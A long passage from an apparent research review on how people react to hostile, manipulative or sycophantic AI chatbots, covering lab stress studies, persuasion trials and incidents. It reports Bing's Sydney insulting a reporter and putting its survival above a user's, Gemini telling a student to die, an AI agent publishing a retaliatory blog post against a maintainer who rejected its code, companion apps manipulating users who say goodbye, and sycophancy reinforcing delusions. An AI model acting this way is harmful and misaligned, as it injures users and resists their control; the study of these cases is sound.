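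The chatbot experiments tested memories of a stranger's robbery and of an article, but people can also form false memories of their own lives. Chan and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of eight studies in which researchers suggested invented events to 423 people, about 30% of whom formed a false memory. The rate rose to 46% when the suggestion included facts about the person and asked them to imagine the event, but did not include a photograph of it. A chatbot that stores what users say about their childhoods would have such facts and could, in one sentence, ask users to imagine an event.

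## Hostility from machines: laboratory tests and deployed chatbots

The chatbots in the false-memory experiments were polite. Other researchers have tested how people react when an artificial partner ignores, rejects or insults them, and since 2023 several AI systems have treated people this way outside the laboratory. These experiments are better than the public incidents at showing what causes a reaction, although most used simple scripted characters. The incidents involved real products, but nobody systematically followed up the people who experienced them.

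### Why being judged is stressful

Much of this research measures cortisol, a hormone that the adrenal glands release under some kinds of stress. Cortisol frees up energy, which helps in the short term, but researchers have linked prolonged high levels to poorer health. Dickerson and Kemeny (2004), in *Acute Stressors and Cortisol Responses*, pooled 208 laboratory experiments to find out which kinds of stress raise cortisol.

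They expected two conditions to matter. One was social-evaluative threat, in which others may judge a person badly on something important to that person. They counted a task as having this threat if an audience assessed the participant, a camera recorded the performance, or someone else made the participant look bad by comparison. The other was lack of control, meaning participants could not succeed however hard they tried. For example, the task might be too difficult, or someone might harass them while they worked.

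The table gives the average rise in cortisol in standard deviations, a scale on which 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Type of task | Experiments | Average rise in cortisol |
|---|---|---|
| Performance with social-evaluative threat and no control | 51 | 0.92 |
| Performance with social-evaluative threat only | 43 | 0.35 |
| Performance with no control only | 69 | 0.32 |
| Performance with neither | 24 | None |
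| Passive, such as watching a film | 21 | None |

Cortisol was still raised 41 to 60 minutes after tasks that combined both conditions, but had returned to normal within 40 minutes of the other tasks.

An AI opponent can easily create a lack of control, because it never has to concede a point. Whether it can create social-evaluative threat depends on whether people care about being judged by a machine. Dickerson and Kemeny found that a live audience or an unflattering comparison raised cortisol more than a camera did. A chatbot's judgement is immediate, as a live audience's can be, but no other person is present.

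Cortisol is a poor measure of how upset someone feels. In the 69 experiments that also asked participants about their feelings, the more distressing tasks did not produce more cortisol. In one of the pooled experiments, 22 people did a cognitive task for fifteen minutes while someone harassed them, and their cortisol did not rise, although the researchers ran the experiment in the morning, when a rise is harder to detect. Unchanged cortisol therefore does not show that an insult had no effect.

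The length of the task made no difference either. But most of the tasks lasted between a few minutes and an hour, so they provide little evidence about people who argue with a chatbot night after night.

A later meta-analysis again linked cortisol to threat and negative evaluation. Miller (2009), a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, noted in a commentary that the analysis otherwise found little evidence that particular kinds of stress produce particular bodily responses.

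### Exclusion by a computer

The best-known test of rejection by a machine uses Cyberball, a computer game in which three players throw a ball to one another. Some participants get the ball once or twice at the start and then never again. In Scientific American's *The Pain of Exclusion*, the psychologist Kipling Williams describes an early study in which 1,486 people from 62 countries played the game online. After a few minutes of exclusion, people were sad and angry, and reported a weaker sense of belonging, lower self-esteem, and less control and meaning in their lives.

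These players thought that other people were ignoring them. For *How low can you go?* (2004), Williams and two colleagues convinced participants that they were playing against a computer. When excluded, these participants reported about as much harm to their sense of belonging and self-esteem as people who believed the other players were human. The researchers had expected exclusion by a computer to hurt less.

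*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) pooled 120 studies with 11,869 participants and found that exclusion in Cyberball has a large average effect, more than 1.4 standard deviations. But this figure relies partly on a questionnaire that may not measure hurt feelings. *Are artificial agents perceived similarly to humans?* (Rubo and Neumann, 2025) points out that one of its items asks whether the participant felt frustrated during the game. Anyone might be frustrated by a game they cannot play when they have nothing else to do. Without this questionnaire, the average effect is about half as large.

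Cyberball also does not reliably raise cortisol. The experiment with computer players is good evidence that people dislike being left out even by a machine, but weaker evidence that they feel judged by one.

### Thirty conversations with Julia and Daniel

In *The Verbal Interaction Social Threat Task*, Tops, Habel and colleagues (2019) used a setup closer to a hostile chat. They told 61 first-year students who had recently moved to Aachen, Germany, that they would chat online with two other students, Julia and Daniel. In fact, a computer sent prewritten replies.

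Each participant started 30 short conversations by choosing one of four opening sentences, many of which revealed something about the participant's personality or interests. Julia and Daniel appeared to type for a few seconds and then answered. The rejection group received dismissive or insulting replies in 20 of the 30 conversations, while the control group received only neutral or friendly ones. To make the replies matter more, the researchers told participants they would later work with Julia and Daniel on a task for money.

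The rejected students were angrier, less happy and more surprised, and were less willing to work with Julia and Daniel. They rated the pair's fairness at 4.2 out of 8, compared with 7.4 in the control group. But the anger was mild, and their ratings of fear and sadness hardly changed.

Neither cortisol nor heart rate rose. Cortisol usually falls during the afternoon, as it did in most participants, but it stayed level in the rejected women. Tops and colleagues suggest that this may have been a stress response, but this is hard to assess because these women already had higher cortisol than the women in the control group before the first insult.

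Only five of the 61 participants said afterwards that they had doubted Julia and Daniel were real, so the experiment tested how people respond to written rejection from someone they believe is human. People who know that software is producing the insults may well care less. Even when the replies seemed to come from classmates, they caused more irritation than distress. But all the participants were healthy, and the replies came from a script that could not build on what a person had said earlier.

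### Unfriendly virtual people

Virtual reality lets researchers confront participants with a hostile character without pretending that it is human. Gado and Gamer (2025) ran two such experiments, with 48 women each, for *Studying the influence of single social interactions on approach and avoidance behavior*. Each participant explored a virtual holiday flat and then greeted three male characters on the terrace. One introduced himself warmly, another glanced up from his phone, and the third came towards her and shouted, "What the heck are you looking at? Get lost!"

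The women rated the unfriendly man as more frightening than the friendly one and felt angrier with him. Their pupils were wider during nearly the whole encounter with him, and their heart rate rose briefly and then dropped. Their skin conductance, a common measure of arousal that increases with sweating, did not differ. So a single outburst from a cartoon stranger can cause a measurable reaction.

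Gado and Gamer recruited women with a wide range of social anxiety, the fear of being judged or humiliated by others. More anxious women reported more fear of all the characters and, in the second experiment, especially of the unfriendly one. But their bodies did not react more strongly. Either anxious people interpret the same bodily reaction as more frightening, or the experiments were too small to detect a difference. Either possibility is a reason to ask people how they feel, because researchers might not have identified the more frightened participants from heart monitoring alone.

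The researchers left out women who could not remember which man had been unfriendly, two in the first experiment and nine in the second, so the results cover only women on whom the encounter made some impression. Gado and Gamer found no significant difference in heart rate or skin conductance during the few minutes after the outburst, when the women walked around the flat with the two men.

### Virtual versions of the Trier Social Stress Test

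The Trier Social Stress Test is a standard way to create social-evaluative threat. *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm* (Frisch, Häusser and Mojzisch, 2015) describes it as a mock job interview. Participants give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of a panel, so they face both judgement and a task they cannot fully control. Researchers have also run the test with a panel of virtual characters. According to Rubo and Neumann, participants reported stress and showed bodily signs of it even when told that a computer controlled the panel.

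The evidence that people can feel judged by software is weaker than it looks, because in some of these studies experimenters secretly listened from another room or behind a one-way mirror and controlled the characters themselves. Participants who suspected this could have felt judged by the experimenters instead. Even those who believed the cover story might have thought that someone would watch a recording later.

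Tops and colleagues describe a version of the test with a human panel hidden behind a one-way mirror. Men's cortisol rose about as much as with a visible panel, while women showed no response. If this result is reliable, some people can feel judged without seeing an evaluator's face, which is relevant to text conversations.

The appearance of a virtual audience also matters. In Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), *Designing for Comfort in VR Public Speaking*, 132 students gave speeches in virtual reality to either realistic or cartoon-like listeners. Students who faced the realistic listeners had higher skin conductance. Their reports of feeling threatened did not explain the difference. The study did not use the Trier test, and no group spoke without an audience, so the result does not show how stressful a virtual audience is in itself. A chat window has no face, so its appearance should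 cause less stress than that of a realistic character.

### How much these reactions mean

Rubo and Neumann object more broadly that such experiments mostly capture brief, shallow reactions. People are polite to computers out of habit, for example, without believing that computers have feelings. Heart rate and cortisol also respond to tasks that don't involve other people. Researchers have usually measured the effects during the experiment or within an hour of it, while the rejection that harms people at school or in a family often lasts for months or years.

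Many experiments also depend on deception. In one meta-analysis of how people respond to computer-controlled and human-controlled characters, 19 of the 20 studies used computer control throughout and told some participants that a human was in control. If those participants did not believe it, both groups thought they were dealing with a machine, and finding no difference between them would prove very little.

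In some studies, people respond differently to humans and machines. Rubo and Neumann cite experiments in which characters that people believed to be human caused stronger bodily arousal. In another experiment, socially anxious people revealed more intimate information to a virtual character than to a person, perhaps because they were less afraid of being judged. If so, contemptuous messages from a chatbot would also be easier to bear than the same messages from a person.

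The objection is fair, and it means these experiments cannot prove that hostile machines cause lasting harm, but it does not show that such machines are harmless. The characters were strangers who knew almost nothing about the participants and said very little. None of the experiments tested a modern language model that attacked a person who had confided in it for weeks.

### Hostile messages from Bing, Gemini and an AI agent

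In February 2023 Microsoft gave testers access to a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot ran on a model from OpenAI and sometimes called itself Sydney, an internal code name. When Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, questioned it about its mistakes, it compared him to Hitler and insulted his face and teeth. It told Marvin von Hagen, a German student who had published its confidential instructions, that it would probably put its own survival before his.

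Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, talked to Sydney for two hours. He encouraged it to describe its darkest wishes, and it eventually declared its love for him and insisted that he was unhappy in his marriage. Roose published the full transcript and wrote that he had trouble sleeping afterwards. His account describes passing distress in a healthy adult who was testing the system.

Microsoft said that sessions of fifteen or more questions could confuse the model or lead it to respond in a tone the company had not intended, and soon limited conversations to five turns. The limit also stopped ordinary long conversations.

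In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told Vidhay Reddy, a graduate student in Michigan, that he was a burden on society and asked him to die. He had been using it for coursework about older people, and the message followed a routine quiz question, with no visible provocation. He told CBS News that the message had frightened him for more than a day. Google called the reply nonsensical, said it broke the company's rules and promised to prevent similar ones.

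Gemini's message was a single reply, not a sustained attack, and such replies seem to be very rare. But a product with hundreds of millions of users will sometimes send one to someone who is already thinking about suicide. Reddy's sister made this point at the time, and it holds even if the average user can shrug off such a message.

By 2026 an AI agent could attack someone without being in a conversation with them. In February an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the project, rejected it under the project's policy on AI contributions. The agent then published a blog post that used what it had found about his past work to accuse him by name of prejudice and insecurity. It later posted an apology.

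Shambaugh could not escape the public post by closing a chat window. The post also created social-evaluative threat, since he could worry about what human readers might think of him even if he did not care about being criticized by a machine. He wrote that the post had done him little damage but that a similar attack could seriously hurt someone else.

These incidents are better documented than most. Roose published his whole conversation, Reddy's was available through a link on Google's site, and the agent's post was public. The causes are less certain. Google never explained in detail what produced the message. An anonymous person who claimed to run the Matplotlib agent said they had not told it to write the post, but outsiders cannot easily check this. Accounts of hostile chatbots in lawsuits against developers remain allegations until the conversations are in evidence.

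### Manipulative goodbyes

A user's main protection against a hostile chatbot is to leave, and some companion apps make that harder. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In three collections of chat logs, between 11% and 23% of conversations included a farewell, and the share rose above half in the most active conversations.

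The researchers collected 200 conversations from each of six popular apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two researchers judged whether the app's reply was manipulative.

Five of the six apps gave manipulative replies when users said goodbye. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which its makers designed for well-being, gave none, and including it lowers the average to about 31%. The figures come from simulated users at the start of a relationship, although De Freitas and colleagues call these goodbyes "real farewells". Long-term users may get different replies.

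The most common tactic, in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the chatbot would suffer (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%), hinted at something the user would miss (16%), refused to let the user go (13%) or ignored the goodbye (3%). These shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used two tactics.

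De Freitas and colleagues then tested all of these tactics except ignoring the goodbye. They had 1,161 adults chat for fifteen minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could leave immediately or stay up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

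| Jessie's reply | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
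| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The often-quoted finding that manipulation increased engagement "up to 14 times" refers to the number of messages people sent after the hint that Jessie had one more thing to say. The multiple is large because people sent almost no messages after a neutral farewell. The same hint kept them in the conversation about 80 seconds longer.

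The hint kept people in the conversation by making them curious, not because they were enjoying themselves. In another experiment, it worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. The other replies made people angry, and anger led them to write more but not to stay longer. Guilt had no measurable effect, perhaps because people do not become very attached to a chatbot in fifteen minutes.

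The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after the goodbye. In about three-quarters, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, and one reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough." When Jessie grabbed the participant's arm, a third of those who wrote back reacted with discomfort or hostility, for example by asking, "Are you threatening me?" About a fifth reacted that way when Jessie pleaded, but only 4% did when it hinted that it had more to say.

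Users' anger is not a reliable warning sign, because the hint, the reply that kept people talking longest, annoyed almost nobody and did not make them more likely to quit. A company that tracks how many users leave has a reason to remove clingy or threatening replies, which drive people away, but no similar reason to remove the hint.

These experiments measured how long participants kept chatting and how irritated they were, not whether they were harmed. The researchers had told participants to say goodbye, so some may not have wanted to leave, and staying had little downside for them. Nobody has tested whether the same replies would keep a distressed person in an abusive conversation. De Freitas and colleagues leave psychological harm to future research.

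Participants' comments on Reddit after the study suggest who might be at risk. Several compared Jessie to a possessive partner. It reminded one of them of a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide if he left, and of another who had hit him. A line that most people find silly may be much more upsetting to someone with that history.

It is also unclear whether the companies intended the behaviour. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and a character who grabs the user's arm may be playing a role from a romance or a thriller. Companies benefit when users stay, but the study cannot show whether the behaviour is a deliberate tactic or something the model learned from fiction or from its users' preferences.

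### When the user begins the abuse

In many chats with AI companions, the user is hostile first. For *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), Chu, Gerard and colleagues collected more than 30,000 screenshots of conversations, mostly about five turns long, that people had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. An automated tool found extreme harassment, violence, sexual content or self-harm in 27% of them.

Chatbots tended to follow the user's lead. Their replies were less angry than users' messages on average, but became angrier after an angry message. When one user swore at a chatbot, it replied in capital letters. Chu and colleagues used another AI model to classify the replies to abusive messages. The chatbots played along with about 45% of harassment and with 60% to 70% of sexual or violent messages, and refused or deflected less than 10% of the time.

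When someone starts a fight while upset, such a chatbot may escalate it, whereas a friend would ask what was wrong. Self-harm was the only subject on which the chatbots went along with users less often, but they did not always respond well. One replied "Goodbye" to a user who wrote of planning to die that night.

Chu and colleagues say that users start most of the abuse, but their counts are closer than this suggests. Users first became extremely harassing in their opening turn in 827 conversations, and chatbots did so in 679. In the second turn, chatbots first became extremely harassing in 780 conversations and users in 529. Some of these chatbots were answering a hostile user, but the counts do not show how many.

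The percentages are rough. When two people checked 100 of the automated classifications, they agreed with only 61%. "Playing along" also ranges from joining in a violent story that both sides treat as fiction to agreeing with a user who mocks minorities.

Above all, the screenshots are not a representative sample of conversations. People post what is shocking or funny, and a screenshot can leave out whatever came before. Many Reddit users responded to the worst examples with jokes and praise, so the people who posted those examples were probably not the ones most hurt by a chatbot. Someone who felt humiliated would have less reason to show the conversation to strangers.

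## Chatbots that argue: persuasion and possible benefits, 2024 to 2026

Vidhay Reddy and Scott Shambaugh did not ask for the attacks they received from AI, but Cai and colleagues think some people would benefit from requesting one. They argue that developers have made language models servile, partly by training them on people's immediate ratings of replies. These ratings favour the replies that cause the least discomfort, which may not be the ones that help the user most in the long run.

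### The case for antagonistic AI

Cai and colleagues suggest that an AI that opposes its users could make them confront their assumptions, build resilience and develop healthier boundaries in relationships. They also list catharsis, entertainment, stronger ideas, and closer bonds between people who go through something uncomfortable together. Most of these claims rest on analogies to existing practices. Companies appoint devil's advocates to find flaws in a plan, and in psychodrama, a form of therapy, patients agree to let other people act out situations from their lives.

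One of the designers told a deliberately rude model about a personal problem. It replied, in effect, that the designer had better things to do than think about it, and the designer put down the phone and did something else. Ordinary GPT-4 offered sympathy and a bulleted list, which kept the designer typing but brought no relief. A dismissive reply might help someone who is brooding over a small problem, but it could hurt someone whose problem is serious.

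Cai and colleagues held a two-hour workshop to find out whether other people saw uses for such systems. They recruited 17 people from university mailing lists and their own networks. Participants spent five minutes each on describing how current AI behaves, listing the opposite traits, and thinking of ways those opposite traits could help someone. Five teams then spent 45 minutes designing imaginary products. Holmes.ai would argue with users who were about to make a bad decision, such as overspending on food deliveries. The Coming-Out Assistant would play a homophobic person so that young LGBTQ+ people could practise responding. Tough Love would give brutally honest feedback at work.

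Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a workshop like this cannot show that its ideas work. The organisers asked for benefits, most participants were already enthusiastic about new technology, and the products were fictional. The claim about resilience also holds only if people who are hurt now become stronger later. In the Stanford encounter groups, students hurt during the meetings seldom showed any benefit six months afterwards.

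Cai and colleagues set three conditions for using antagonism responsibly: consent, context and framing. Consent means that users opt in after a thorough briefing, which might include warnings from earlier users. They can adjust how harsh the system is and stop it at any time, as with a safeword. The system must also keep to what they agreed to, so it must not insult the identity of someone who agreed only to harsh criticism of their ideas. Cai and colleagues suspect that any benefit depends on the user being in control.

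Context covers the user's mood, character and circumstances, which can make the same system helpful one day and harmful the next. Designers should ask users whether they feel ready, because sensors and automated guesses can be wrong. Framing means explaining the purpose of the hostility, or placing it in a story, so that users feel they are playing a part and can keep some distance from what the AI says.

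Murray's experiment would have failed the conditions on consent and framing, since the students had not agreed to an attack and did not know its purpose. But the conditions are hard to reconcile with some of the techniques that Cai and colleagues list, which include intimidation, guilt-tripping and gaslighting (making people doubt their own perceptions). Users are harder to deceive when they know exactly how a system will do it, and those who have begun to doubt their own judgement are badly placed to decide when to stop.

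The paper's most convincing example of useful antagonism is also its mildest. Cai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to criticise their draft as harshly as possible. The output criticised them for not taking ethics seriously enough and for having no evidence for the benefits. They felt defensive at first, then revised the paper. They had chosen the criticism, it was about their work, and they could check whether it was right.

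### Practising against an AI

People who expect a hostile interview, debate or family argument might want to rehearse it with AI first. Debating offers a direct test of whether such practice improves skill. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave a coaching tool to 43 debaters who had just lost a persuasion contest to AI. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Over two four-hour sessions, they could argue with the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's mind, and see what the AI would have said in their place.

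Afterwards the debaters wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but they were not significantly more persuasive. Experts may have little left to learn, so beginners might gain more. The result also concerns persuasiveness, not the ability to stay calm under attack.

The best trial of rehearsal for anxious people did not include hostility. *Designing and evaluating LLM-driven coaching agents for VR public speaking practice* (Chang, Che and Zhang, 2026) reports a trial with 120 people, mostly students, who felt at least some anxiety about public speaking. Each participant put on a virtual reality headset, gave a two-minute speech to three virtual judges and a small audience, heard about a minute and a half of feedback from the judges, and then gave a second speech. A randomly chosen half heard comments that a language model had written about their own speech,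 and the others heard recorded general advice.

Participants rated their distress from 0 to 100. After the first speech, the averages were 60 with tailored feedback and 61 with general advice. After the second, they were 42 and 55. A month later, when everyone gave another speech without new coaching, the averages were 46 and 58.

Chang and colleagues chose judges because people with this anxiety fear being judged, but they made the judges kind. The judges began with what the speaker had done well, offered only a few small suggestions, and never frowned or mocked anyone. One judge applied mild pressure by naming a single weakness and setting a short exercise, such as answering an objection. Every participant who received tailored feedback heard from this judge and two gentler ones, so the trial cannot show whether the pressure helped.

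The judges were supportive in both groups, so the trial also cannot show whether a hostile panel would have worked better or worse. The difference between the groups came from the tailored feedback. Participants returned to the same virtual classroom each time, and nobody tested them in front of a real audience or had independent judges rate their speeches. The trial therefore supports practising with a considerate AI but provides no evidence for the harsher rehearsal that the Coming-Out Assistant would offer.

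### What argument by AI achieves

Research on arguing with chatbots drew wide attention in 2024, when Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with an AI had reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. Boissin and colleagues later found that such dialogues also worked when people thought they were talking to a human. A review cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that the dialogues reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. Other experiments have used AI to persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, so the method can also promote false claims.

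*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments on political opinions, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 issues. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Both increased persuasiveness more than tailoring the arguments to the person or using a larger model. The same methods also made the models less accurate.

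It was still unclear whether AI was more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference (0.02 standard deviations). But the results varied widely between studies, and four of the seven used single messages, not conversations. Several used GPT-3, a much weaker model than later ones. The search ended in May 2025, so the average is weak evidence of what newer models can do in a live argument.

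The 2026 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues produced clearer results from 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Human persuaders who did well could win up to £1,000, or £10 if they were randomly chosen members of the public. The table compares each group's effect with that of a non-political chat.

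| Human persuaders | Average shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to professional fundraisers.

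Most of the effect wore off within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers gave people a new chance to donate about four and a half months later.

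### More turns, more weeks and more personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that AI is more persuasive than human debaters because it makes more factual claims, rather than because it never tires. When the AI was made to write about as briefly and slowly as coached debaters, it was no more persuasive than the debaters, even though it kept people talking for as many turns as the unrestricted AI. The restricted AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted one.

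The number of claims therefore seems to matter more than the number of turns. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when the AI was making things up. A user who runs out of answers to such a system may have lost the argument to false claims that nobody could check in time.

However, Hackenburg and colleagues did not randomly assign people to short and long conversations, and they capped every conversation at ten turns, so their results don't show what happens over a hundred turns.

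To test persuasion over a longer period, Velez and colleagues built a general-purpose chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks later, these participants' opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants had a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly against their view, and their opinions moved about ten times as much, by 0.36 standard deviations.

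This is good evidence that occasional hints have little cumulative effect, but weaker evidence about sustained argument, because four in ten people in the secret group never heard about basic income from the chatbot. The rest usually heard about it only a few times, in passages of around 54 words. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more chances to bring it up heard more arguments but were no more persuaded.

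The comparison also favours the open conversation, since the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some of the hints were weeks old. But timing does not explain the whole gap, because the hints' effect was still under a third as large as the open conversation's among people who had given the chatbot an opening within a day of the survey.

Although the hints were few, participants in the secret group were more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. An AI that argued for its view every night would presumably lose more users, except those who could not easily leave.

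The evidence on personal data is also limited. Personalisation played only a minor part in the 2025 trials, but those trials measured how much people's views on political issues changed. Knowing that someone fears abandonment may do little to help change their view on tax, but it could still help an opponent choose what to attack, as the essays did in Murray's study.

### Untested: repetition, identity and distress

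None of these trials had an AI argue openly with the same person day after day, but researchers are beginning to collect data for studying this. *Talk2AI* (2026) contains more than 30,000 conversational turns from people who returned for several persuasive conversations with AI, along with measures of their personality and how much each session persuaded them.

The trials also did not include personal attacks on users. The models in the 2026 trials were instructed to persuade by providing information, and people found the AI fundraiser more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the human ones. The results show that an AI can change opinions without hostility, but they cannot be used to predict what happens when it tells users that they are stupid, selfish or beyond help.

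Most participants were paid volunteers, and the researchers asked mainly about their opinions. But in *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) also asked people how they felt. They had 360 people each talk for three minutes with one of eight chatbots raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. Half the chatbots were optimistic and half were pessimistic.

The pessimistic chatbots left people in a worse mood and feeling less in control, and seemed less competent to them. Donations did not differ significantly between the eight chatbots, though people gave slightly more to the pessimistic ones. So a chatbot can make people feel worse without much change in what they do. The content may have caused the low mood, because the pessimistic chatbots had instructions never to mention hope and to dwell on loss and death. Genç and colleagues did not check how long the low mood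 lasted.

Chatbots already use persuasion with users in distress, even when nobody has asked for it. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated thousands of everyday conversations with five models, some of them about mental health. All but three of 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63% of human replies to similar questions on Reddit. The list of techniques includes giving a logical reason and offering encouragement, the most common technique in the mental health conversations, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. Because the users were simulated, the study cannot show whether such replies change what a distressed person believes.

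### Arguing with people who had posted toxic comments

For *Taming Toxic Talk*, Foote and colleagues worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities between August 2023 and April 2024. They invited people to talk to a chatbot after a moderator or an automatic filter removed a comment of theirs that a separate program also rated as toxic. The 893 people who agreed to take part were unpaid, and some were angry before the chatbot said anything. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to a control group that had no conversation.

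In the first wave, the chatbot quoted the removed comment and asked, "Why do you think you wrote that?" Depending on the version, it then explained what was wrong with the comment, told a story to illustrate the point, or appealed to the community's rules. Many people defended themselves or found the chatbot condescending, and one asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?"

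For the second wave, the researchers made the chatbot more casual and had it say less about the removed comment. It opened by asking what makes an online conversation productive, or whether the person had done anything online that they were not proud of. Hostility fell from 29% of conversations to 11%, and the share in which people reflected on their own behaviour rose from 12% to 34%. Some people wrote about loneliness or how their upbringing had taught them to hit back.

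The gentler approach probably helped, but the researchers did not assign people to the two waves at random. The first invitation mentioned the removed comment, and 20% of people accepted. The second asked more generally about how they interacted on Reddit, and only 9% accepted. People who were still angry may have been less interested in a general chat, which would have made the second wave calmer whatever the chatbot said. The researchers also switched from GPT-3.5 to the more capable GPT-4 during the study.

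In the month after the conversations, people who had talked to either kind of chatbot posted about as many toxic comments as the control group. Those who had reflected on their behaviour did not improve more than those who had not. People who had been more toxic beforehand were also more likely to be hostile to the chatbot, so the thoughtful conversations may have been with people who seldom posted such comments anyway. The conversations were also short, typically three messages from each side, so a month of better behaviour was a lot to expect.

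### Persistence or manner?

In the trials on political opinions, the AI seems to have persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information quickly, rather than through persistence or manner. When it wrote less, people thought its arguments were much weaker and felt they had learned less, while their enjoyment and sense of being understood fell about half as much. The human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

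Manner seems to matter more for how people feel and how they treat the chatbot. The results from Reddit and from the wildlife charity both suggest this, though each has another possible explanation. Confrontational counselling also tends to make clients more resistant. But people can dislike an opponent and still change their minds. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot that opposed participants' views shifted their opinions more than the other chatbots did, even though participants trusted it less and thought it communicated less well. That may be partly because a chatbot that agrees with people gives them little reason to change their minds.

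Researchers who study hostile chatbots would therefore need to measure distress as well as opinions, and to separate disagreement from rudeness. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) separated the two by giving its agreeing, neutral and challenging chatbots the same instructions on tone, so any difference between them should come from whether they agreed with the user. To test hostility, researchers could have a chatbot make the same arguments politely to some people and contemptuously to others over several weeks. An ethics committee might approve this for healthy volunteers who knew what to expect, but probably not for people in distress.

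## Long conversations that harm by agreeing, 2025 to 2026

Several researchers think that in long conversations a chatbot's agreement is more dangerous than its hostility. People who dislike a hostile chatbot can usually close the window, but they have no reason to leave an agreeable one. Morrin writes that many clinicians are seeing a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks.

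*Technological folie à deux*, by Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, explains how this could happen. The title borrows a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. A user mentions an unusual belief, and the chatbot, which flatters, plays along and seems human, reinforces it. The user then states the belief more confidently, and the chatbot agrees with the stronger version. People who are isolated, or who already have trouble testing their beliefs against reality, have less to interrupt this loop.

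Some evidence suggests that sycophantic chatbots also harm ordinary users, though the effects are far milder than delusions. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* summarises research by Cheng and colleagues, who found that people preferred and trusted sycophantic chatbots. These chatbots made people more confident in their own beliefs and less willing to repair conflicts with others.

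### Chat logs from 19 users

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, according to them or their families. Many belonged to a support group for such users. Their logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as "user expresses suicidal thoughts". Google's Gemini 3 Flash then processed each message, along with the three before it, and scored how well each code fitted. The researchers checked 560 of these classifications and agreed with 78%. They read every message that Gemini had labelled suicidal or violent, and rejected 12 of the 81 suicidal labels and 51 of the 133 violent ones.

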